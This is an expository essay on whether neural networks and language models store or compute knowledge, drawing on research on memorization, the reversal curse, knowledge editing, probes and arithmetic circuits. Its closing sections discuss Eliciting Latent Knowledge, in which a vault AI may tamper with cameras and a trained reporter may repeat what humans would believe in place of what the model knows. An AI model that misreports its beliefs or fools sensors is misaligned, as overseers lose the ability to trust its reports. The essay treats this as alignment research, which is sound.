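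A better human comparison is someone who adds well but memorized one wrong sum as a child and still gives it automatically. She knows how to work out the sum, but she doesn't know the right answer until she does. Unlike the network, she might one day notice the conflict and correct herself. The two-layer networks have no step that compares the computed answer with the stored one. They add up the scores from all the neurons and output the answer with the highest total.

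Pruning adds no information, so a network that gives the right sum once someone removes a few neurons must already have had everything it needed. That is a good reason to say that it has learned to add. But the person who prunes it has to decide which of its two answers to keep, and nothing in the network favors 37. If networks can know anything, this one knows how to add without knowing that 100 + 50 makes 37. The case that a network knows the sum is much stronger if it gives 37 despite the wrong label, as the one with strong weight decay does for its mislabeled pairs.

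## Do facts stored by language models survive a change of question?

We can ask a language model about one stored fact in many ways because it accepts any wording, whereas a network that only does sums accepts just a pair of numbers. Suppose the model's training text included the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815". If the model has stored the fact, it should also be able to answer "When is Ada Lovelace's birthday?" If it produces the date only after the words it saw in training, it may have stored just the sentence.

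### A hundred thousand invented people

Ordinary language models are hard to test in this way because their training text covers so much of the internet that it may include the reworded question too. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) therefore invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. The sentences gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work, always in that order. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, and worked for Meta Platforms. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the employers at random, so a person's employer can't be inferred from their name.

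They trained a small language model on nothing but these biographies, going through them 540 times. Given the text before a detail, the model then predicted the detail's first word more than 99% of the time. Next they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it how to answer questions, and tested it on the other half. It had memorized those people's biographies too, but it got only 9.7% of the answers right. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes.

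Varying the biographies in training made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| one | 9.7% |
| five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| five, in the same words but shuffled | 70% |
| five, in different words and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read the details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could name the employer nearly 100% of the time at the words just before it, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently linked "Meta Platforms" to the whole run of details before it rather than to Anya. A question that contains only her name lacks that cue. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared,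 presumably because the name was then the only cue that came before every detail.

Training data about other people also affected the model's accuracy. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the single biographies were unchanged. Only the model trained with the celebrities can correctly answer a question about where Anya worked, but an account of knowledge that considers only the source of an answer can't distinguish the two models.

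### Using a date without writing it down

Someone who knows that Anya was born in October can also say whether the month's number is even. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on models that could state almost everyone's birth date. After training on the answers for 10,000 people, a model answered correctly for 75.9% of the others, which is poor given that guessing gives 50% and there are only twelve months to sort. Training on 25,000 people raised this to 86.4%, but a model that first wrote down the month got 98.6%. Some models that could give a full birth date couldn't give the year alone, because in training the year had always followed the month and day.

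The 2023 version of GPT-4 had similar trouble. It could state birth dates with 99% accuracy, but when asked which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right 52.3% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this separates models from people, who can do such tasks in their heads. However, a person asked whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year also has to think of 1942 first, though silently. Having to write the date down is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't have it. It is also less of a handicap for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which by default write intermediate text, usually called thinking, before they answer.

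### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

Rewording a sentence many times does not help if the question runs in the opposite direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but either the name always came first or the description did. Then they asked questions in both directions:

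| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training sentence put the name first, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name when asked who had directed the film. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt instead, models could reverse it easily. So the models could make the inference, but training on a sentence didn't lead them to store its reverse.

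GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but for those same pairs it could name the parent's child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI can check the order in which the training text presented each pair.

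The usual explanation is that these models learn by predicting the next word. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B. Changing the training can therefore help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims success with ordinary next-word prediction by adding a certain kind of example to the training data.

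A model that can answer a question and its reverse may still not have stored a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two of the methods that train models to fill in hidden words. The models could answer reversed questions only if training had also made them predict the item they would later have to name. They seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, this training gives the model a second memorized association rather than a better grasp of the first.

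In current models the problem is much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without thinking first, GPT-5 could answer questions about facts it had stored 82.9% of the time in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. These results don't show that GPT-5 infers the reverse of what it reads, since large collections of text often state a fact in both orders.

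### Stable scores and unstable answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but in the worst cases more than 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions when the wording varied.

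Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. The results are compatible because those tests compared overall score distributions, which can stay the same if a new wording makes ten answers wrong and ten others right.

Some of this switching probably comes from guessing. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-choice questions, reliably answering 60 correctly and guessing the other 40 afresh for each wording. It will score about 70 each time, yet about 15 answers, all of them guesses, will switch between right and wrong from one wording to the next. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) says that a right answer followed by a wrong one to a paraphrase suggests the model may have the fact but can't give it reliably. The model may equally have made one lucky guess. Asking each wording several times, as Calderon and colleagues did when they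 collected eight answers to every question, helps to distinguish these cases.

### Giving Prince a new sibling

Researchers can also edit a model's weights to change a stored fact and see what else changes. They developed methods for this partly to update facts that had become outdated since training. A good edit should carry over to whatever follows from the new fact.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains a standard set of tests, RippleEdits, with the singer Prince. Suppose an edit gives him a new sibling. The model should then name the same sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson", and if asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, it should give the new person's. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother. Other questions test logical consequences, such as whose sibling the new person is. *SUIT* (2025) compared three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects:

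| Editing method | Subject under another name | Further fact about the new answer | Logical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 13.1% | 25.6% | 18.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 48.2% | 21.0% |
| SUIT | 100% | 49.7% | 25.7% |

With the two better methods, the new answer carries over to another name for the subject, but most of its logical consequences don't. When the question described the subject instead of naming it, as in "the founder of Paisley Park Records", all three methods scored zero. Even the 100% may overstate the models' ability. *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer some of these questions by copying the edited answer, and a question about "Prince Roger Nelson" has the same answer as one about "Prince".

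Newer methods do better, but the tests are not always demanding. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% improvement over the best earlier method on questions that link two to four facts, using Llama 3 8B. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, which is easier to achieve than getting the model to give the new answer.

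These failures are weaker evidence about the original facts than they might seem. A model may have been trained on hundreds of articles about Prince's family, and an edit changes one association but leaves the rest of what it learned in place. People don't always update everything at once either, and someone who knows that a friend has moved may still set off towards the old house.

A less targeted method is to train the model further on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), this works best when the documents agree with each other and state the claim directly. The realism of the documents and the credibility of the people and institutions making the claim matter much less. This resembles the problem with Lackey's Quinn, who believes whatever Kevin tells him.

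### When the right answer ranks high but doesn't come out

A model can also give a wrong answer even though it assigns the right one a high probability. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the words that Llama 3 8B ranked as most probable for the start of its answer. The top word matched the right answer for 17.2% of questions, and at least one of the top five did for 57.9%. However, they counted any match of three consecutive letters, so "the" would match "Netherlands". Their other test is more convincing. When they stopped Llama 3 70B from answering "unsure", its accuracy on questions about well-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, though some of the new right answers may have been guesses.

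Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison more carefully. For each of about 1,700 questions, they collected 1,000 answers from a model and added the right one if it was missing. They then measured how well a given way of scoring the answers separates right from wrong:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

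One score was the model's probability of producing the answer. Another came from a probe that they had trained, on other questions, to judge from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. When they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the model usually said BMW, which makes an engine called the B58:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
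|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | 0.002 |

$K$ is 3/8 with the first score and 8/8 with the probe's. With the first score, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, average $K$ was about 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the models' output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

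Gekhman and colleagues overstate this result when they call it perfect knowledge, because ranking "Volvo Buses" above five other answers requires much less than believing it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which means it rated the answer as more likely wrong than right.

A wrong answer can also come from a simple bias in the last step. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question about whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and so was right exactly half the time. Yet its score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%. This task tested reasoning from a prompt, not recall of stored facts.

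### Never known, or only out of reach?

When a model fails on a reworded question, it may never have known the fact, or it may have been unable to reach it from that wording. Calderon and colleagues argue that current models mostly have the second problem. They count a fact $f$ as *encoded* if the model gives it more than half the time in at least one of two prompts that repeat the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They count it as *known* only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers to question $q$, the conditions are

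$$\exists q \in E_f:\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall q \in Q_f:\; g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ contains the two prompts and $Q_f$ the four questions. On this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they didn't know between a quarter and a third of them.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt and each question. It would encode 99% of the facts but know 66% ($0.9^4$), even though the questions were no harder than the prompts. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so this effect must be smaller in practice, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

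Two other findings are better evidence that the models had stored the facts. When models built for thinking were allowed to think, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If thinking merely produced better guesses, we would expect a smaller difference. Reversed questions were also harder to answer, but no harder when they were multiple choice, so the models could pick out names that they couldn't produce.

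Human memory works like this too. People sometimes can't recall a name but recognize it at once when someone else says it, and most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. We still say they know the name and the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human case as stark as their result with language models, in which learning a fact in one direction gave no help in the other.

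The opposing argument is that counting any successful prompt makes it too easy for a model to qualify as having a fact. A multiple-choice question contains the answer, and a long passage from Wikipedia may narrow it down. We also normally expect someone who knows a fact to be able to use it. A child can learn to sing every line of a Latin hymn without knowing what any of it means. The model given each biography once seems similar, because it had linked Anya's employer to a string of earlier details rather than to her.

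Unlike the child, that model could probably find the answer by reciting Anya's biography from the beginning, because it would reach the sentence about Meta Platforms, and language models are good at answering questions about text in front of them. We would say that a person knows the words of a song even if they have to sing it from the start to recall the third verse. So a failure on one wording doesn't show that the model never knew the fact. We should also try cues that don't give the answer away, such as the start of the biography or time to think, and deny knowledge only if those fail too.

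This approach is harder to apply to reversed questions. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" gives the model no name to start from. The model could go through every name it has stored until one led to the film, as people sometimes go through the alphabet to find a forgotten name. This would be easy with Berglund and colleagues' 30 invented directors and composers. With every person in a large model's training text, it would take so long that the model would no more know the answer than someone with a telephone directory knows whose number is 555 0142.

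## Do language models recall or compute their arithmetic?

Unlike a birth date, a sum can be worked out, so a language model that answers 95 to 36 + 59 may have recalled the answer or calculated it. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues studied went from storing sums to using a single trigonometric method. Researchers who traced sums through large models found something between stored answers and a single general method.

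### Many neurons that each know part of the answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on questions like "226 − 68 =" with both numbers between 0 and 300. To find which parts of the model matter, they ran it on one question but replaced one part's activity with its activity on another question, such as 21 + 17. The part mattered if the probability of the original answer, 158, fell or that of the other answer, 38, rose. A few parts copy the two numbers and the operation to the end of the question, and the layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

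Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates strongly for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when a number leaves a certain remainder when divided, or when the result has a 5 in the tens place. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

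Suppose, to keep things simple, that only three patterns are at work on 226 − 68, and that each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No other number below 1,000 scores 3. None of the patterns requires calculating the exact difference. A rough comparison of 226 and 68 gives the range, their last digits give the final 8, and their remainders when divided by 3 give the remainder of the result.

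To check that the model relies on these patterns, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of about 29 points on questions that fit the pattern, and by less on other questions. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other patterns still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the patterns that fit a question lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on questions it had answered correctly.

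Llama 3 8B got 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications right. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. A lookup table, by contrast, fails when it has no entry.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The trigonometric method is somewhat similar, since it also adds up partial scores, none of which reliably determines the answer by itself. But its scores all come from one formula that holds for every pair of numbers, while heuristics based on ranges and remainders are not guaranteed to cover every case.

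### A rough estimate and a last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It uses two paths in parallel. One produces a rough estimate of about 92. The other works out the last digit using a stored entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

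The model has memorized the entry for 6 and 9 much as a child memorizes that 6 + 9 is 15, but it doesn't use the entry only for sums. The entry was also active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored item can therefore be one step in a calculation, so the question of whether the model recalled or computed the year has no simple answer.

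When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such guidance. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a carrying step, but the model's account still leaves out the rough estimate that the researchers found.

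Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that the sum is 95, but the model's explanation describes a different process from the one that produced its answer. If the model knows the sum, its knowledge looks like what Sosa calls animal knowledge, not reflective knowledge.

### Deleting the weights that most text doesn't use

Tracing individual sums doesn't tell us how similar arithmetic is to reciting a memorized passage. To compare the two, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed weights tied to memorization from OLMo 2 7B, a language model with publicly available training text, and tested what it could still do (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

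They found these weights by measuring curvature, which is roughly how sharply the loss rises when we move the weights away from their trained values in a given direction. (A direction means changing many weights together in fixed proportions.) For a single memorized passage, the loss rises sharply in some directions, because a small change spoils the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks nearly flat when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many texts rely on remain curved in the average.

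A layer's weights form a matrix $W$, which turns a list of inputs $a$ into a list of outputs. Let $g$ record how the loss would respond to a small change in each output. Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens (words and pieces of words) and calculated the averages

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The main directions $v_j$ of $A$, with strengths $\mu_j$, are the ones along which the inputs are typically large. The main directions $u_i$ of $G$, with strengths $\lambda_i$, are the ones along which a change in the output typically matters to the loss. The matrix is then a sum of pieces,

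$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{with curvature} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j \text{ for each piece}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the amount of each piece in $W$. In three of the later layers, they kept the most curved pieces until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorized passages, although they did use such a list to choose which layers to edit.

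The edit nearly eliminated recitation, while other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| reciting memorized passages from the training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| trivia questions | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| trivia questions with a relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
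| true-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

In one word problem, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. After the edit, it wrote the same steps as before and correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the solution and had lost only the addition. For factual recall, the damage depended on how common the kind of fact was. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

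The edit that impaired the model's recitation of memorized passages also impaired its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized its sums, or that arithmetic may need precise machinery that the model uses for little else. The findings about Llama 3 make the second explanation plausible. A neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 would do very little in most text, so its weights could look flat on average even though it stores no particular sum. The edit shows that arithmetic and recitation both depend on rarely used weights, but not that the model memorized its sums.

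The results also don't fit well with a strict division into two modes. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Zhang (2025) takes grokking as evidence that memorizing and generalizing are distinct solutions rather than points on a continuum, and trains a probe to detect which one a language model is using. The examples of memorizing are prompts, such as famous quotations, that produce nearly the same output every time, while the examples of generalizing are new problems that produce varied outputs. But a model that reliably adds 36 and 59 will answer 95 every time, whether it stored the sum or calculated it, so variation in the output can't show how it got the answer.

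Another approach is to look at what the model learned from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models' reasoning depends on procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something, in their training text. If so, a page that works through one subtraction should help with many others, whereas a page that gives Ada Lovelace's birth date should help mainly with questions about her. Leaving out one worked example would then barely change any answer, so the memorization score would be low. But we couldn't tell from a low score whether the model had learned a complete rule or a set of partial patterns.

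### How far the right answers extend

Williamson's version of safety also counts errors on similar questions. For a network with one adding circuit, that means errors on any sum. If the network uses partial patterns, its methods for two calculations can be more or less similar. The questions 226 − 68 and 228 − 68 probably share many patterns. In Llama 3 8B, the sets of important neurons for two different operations overlap by 54% on average (neurons in both sets as a share of those in either). An error on 228 − 68 should therefore count more against the answer 158 than an error in a multiplication would.

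This means that where a model makes errors matters as well as how many it makes. Imagine two models that each correctly answer 97% of additions of two numbers from 0 to 300. The first model's errors are scattered across the range. The second gets every sum of 528 or more wrong, which is 2,701 of the 90,601 pairs, and the rest right. On Williamson's version, the first model probably doesn't know that 36 + 59 is 95, because it makes mistakes on very similar sums. The second could know this, since all its errors are on much larger sums. But it doesn't know that 300 + 227 is 527, because it would have been wrong if the second number had been one higher. Both models would score about the same on held-out questions drawn at random from the same range.

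Nikankin and colleagues didn't test numbers above 300, so they don't show that accuracy collapses outside some range. But the three patterns for 226 − 68 show how it could. They would fail on 256 − 68 = 188 unless another neuron covered results of that size, because the last digit and the remainder alone can't separate 188 from 33 other numbers below 1,000. A model might have neurons for every range that is common in its training text and few for other ranges. It would then know many sums without knowing how to add in general.

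High accuracy can also reflect the choice of questions. Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, but 75% of divisions. The researchers rounded each quotient down to a whole number, so the right answer to half of the division questions was 0. A model that always answered 0 would score 50% on them without knowing any of the answers.

### People recall 6 + 9 too

Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15 and may round 59 up to 60 to estimate 36 + 59. They combine memory, estimation and procedure, and we still say they know that the answer is 95. So we can't deny that a language model knows an answer just because it partly relies on a memorized table or a rule of thumb.

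A person who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length on paper, but few people can add two nine-digit numbers in their heads. Their mental arithmetic has a limited range, as a model's does, and this doesn't make us doubt that they know the short sums. A model can also extend its range by writing out steps that are each short enough for it to do reliably, though not indefinitely. If each step has an independent 97% chance of being right, a ten-step calculation comes out right only 74% of the time.

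A more important difference is that people can use an estimate to check an answer. Someone who gets 85 for 36 + 59 may notice that it is too small, because 36 + 60 is 96. In the tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate helps produce the answer, so it can't serve as an independent check. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the two paths would not have revealed the mistake. A model could still check its answer by writing out the sum afterwards, as a person might.

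## Why might a trained reporter give human answers instead of the model's beliefs?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition the way people explain theirs, although it had used a different process. Something similar could go wrong if people train one network to report what another has learned about the world. The reporter might learn to give the answers people would give.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. The vault has a camera and many sensors and machines for stopping thieves. Its owner can't work out how to use them all, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is the predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the vault carried them out. The system goes through many sequences and picks one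 whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

But the video can look normal even when the diamond is gone. A thief may have left a fake in its place, or the vault's own actions may have interfered with the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches through enough plans might find one that makes the video from every camera look normal.

Christiano and colleagues say that in such a case the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. They don't define knowledge formally and rely on informal signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably correlates with the diamond's location, and that this correlation helps it predict well. Another is that its prediction fits the actual world much better than a world where the diamond is somewhere else. This second sign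 resembles Flint's test, which compares how a system performs in its own surroundings and in others. It seems to be absent when the fake is flawless, since the same prediction would be just as accurate if the real diamond were still there. However, Christiano and colleagues don't treat any of the signs as necessary, and they think that what the predictor knows is obvious in their examples.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers getting at what the predictor knows by adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can't reliably label the hard cases, so they would train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones. This is reasonable because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and translating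 that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

### Three reporters that agree in training

A reporter could get every training question right in at least three ways. A *memorizing reporter* stores the labels and guesses on any new question. Christiano and colleagues set aside failures this crude, which they expect ordinary regularization to prevent.

A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and gives the human description that matches that location.

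A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's state, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Here are their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" in three situations where the predictor correctly represents the diamond as gone:

| Situation | Right answer | Memorizing reporter | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
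| in training: a thief carries the diamond out past the camera | no | no | no | no |
| new: a thief lowers it through a hatch in full view | no | a guess | no | no |
| new: a thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | no | a guess | yes | no |

People have to label the held-out questions too, so a trustworthy test can include only situations they understand. Suppose it has 1,000 new questions of this kind, and "yes" is the right answer to half of them. The memorizing reporter will get about 500 right, while the human simulator and the direct translator will get all 1,000. Held-out accuracy identifies the memorizing reporter, as it identified networks that had only stored sums. But the human simulator has also learned a rule that works on new questions. It predicts what people would conclude, so it will give the wrong answer when people are wrong.

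Learning a rule is therefore not enough to make a reporter honest. In Musat's two-weight model, one more example, such as 3 + 5 = 8, would have ruled out doubling. But adding more questions that people label correctly can't rule out the human simulator, because it gives the same answers to them as the direct translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, still uses this distinction between reporters, and trains language models under several standards of oversight.

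### When people mislabel a question

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 questions and get 20 wrong because the camera footage is misleading. The human simulator makes the same 20 mistakes, so it matches every label. The direct translator matches only 99.8% of them, so training will tend to favor the human simulator.

Weight decay overcame random wrong labels in experiments by Doshi and colleagues, but it may not work here because people who trust a tampered camera make mistakes that follow a pattern. The human simulator reproduces this pattern without storing each mistake.

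Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the harm from bad labels. Training could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong, or another AI could point out how a labeller might be mistaken. People could also recheck the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly. If the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem earlier, put more weight on bad labels. Christiano and colleagues treat them as a secondary problem because a reporter trained on perfect labels could still become a human simulator.

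*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both claims. In the paper, an agent is *robustly capable* if it gets the best possible training score however its environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another *may* still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

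This second theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It doesn't establish how likely the bad result is, and it covers only methods that select agents by behaviour alone. It therefore doesn't rule out a method that also selects for how the reporter arrives at its answers.

### From the diamond to the report

Sensitivity, the condition that an answer would have been different if the fact had been different, can help us find where a report goes wrong. The fact has to make a difference to the predictor's state, and the state has to make a difference to the report. Suppose the diamond is safe, the predictor represents it as safe, and both the human simulator and the direct translator answer "yes". We can then ask what they would have answered in other situations:

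| What might have happened instead | Diamond, according to the predictor's state | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| a theft in full view | gone | no | no |
| a theft behind a fake picture | gone | yes | no |
| a theft behind a fake picture, by a method the predictor can't model | safe | yes | yes |
| no theft, but the predictor wrongly expects one behind a fake picture | gone | yes | no |

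The human simulator's report changes only when the predicted video changes in a way that people would notice. Whether its original "yes" was sensitive therefore depends on how the diamond could most easily have gone missing. If the easiest theft was by a clumsy thief who would be seen on the video, the report would have changed to "no". But if the vault stops every clumsy thief, the easiest theft may be one hidden by a fake picture, in which case the report would still have been "yes". Better defences against ordinary thieves can therefore make the human simulator's true answers less sensitive.

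Both links have to hold in the same situation. The human simulator's report follows the predictor's state when the theft is in full view, but this doesn't help if the relevant theft is hidden.

The direct translator's report depends on the predictor's state, so it also repeats the predictor's errors. In the third row both reporters are wrong, because the predictor missed the theft. In the last row the direct translator reports a theft that hasn't happened, while the human simulator gives the right answer. The human simulator would have given that answer whether or not the thief had come.

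A memorized answer to a training question can be true and sensitive to the fact without depending on the predictor at all. If the diamond had been missing when the labeller watched the video, the label would have been "no", and the memorizing reporter would have stored that instead. Its answer is therefore no evidence of what the predictor represents.

Honesty and truth therefore come apart. For Friedl and colleagues, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In symbols, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

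$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

where $P_A$ is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world and $o$ is what it observes. If the predictor gives a 70% probability to the diamond being in the vault, the honest answer is "yes", even if a thief has taken it. Friedl and colleagues also prove that in suitable environments a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Short of that, an honest reporter is only as good a source about the diamond as the predictor is.

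A dishonest reporter can still be a useful source, as Lackey's creationist teacher is for her pupils. A human simulator could be right about thousands of ordinary thefts. But the reporter was built for the cases where a human simulator's answers no longer match the predictor's state, and the owner would have no warning of those cases.

### Better-informed labellers

One way to favor the direct translator is to label situations that would fool an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 will conclude that the camera is working properly. The direct translator will give the right label, but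 a reporter that simulates this observer won't.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets the operator's cases right because the operator used an idea people can understand. It fails only when the vault's AI exploits something outside human understanding, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

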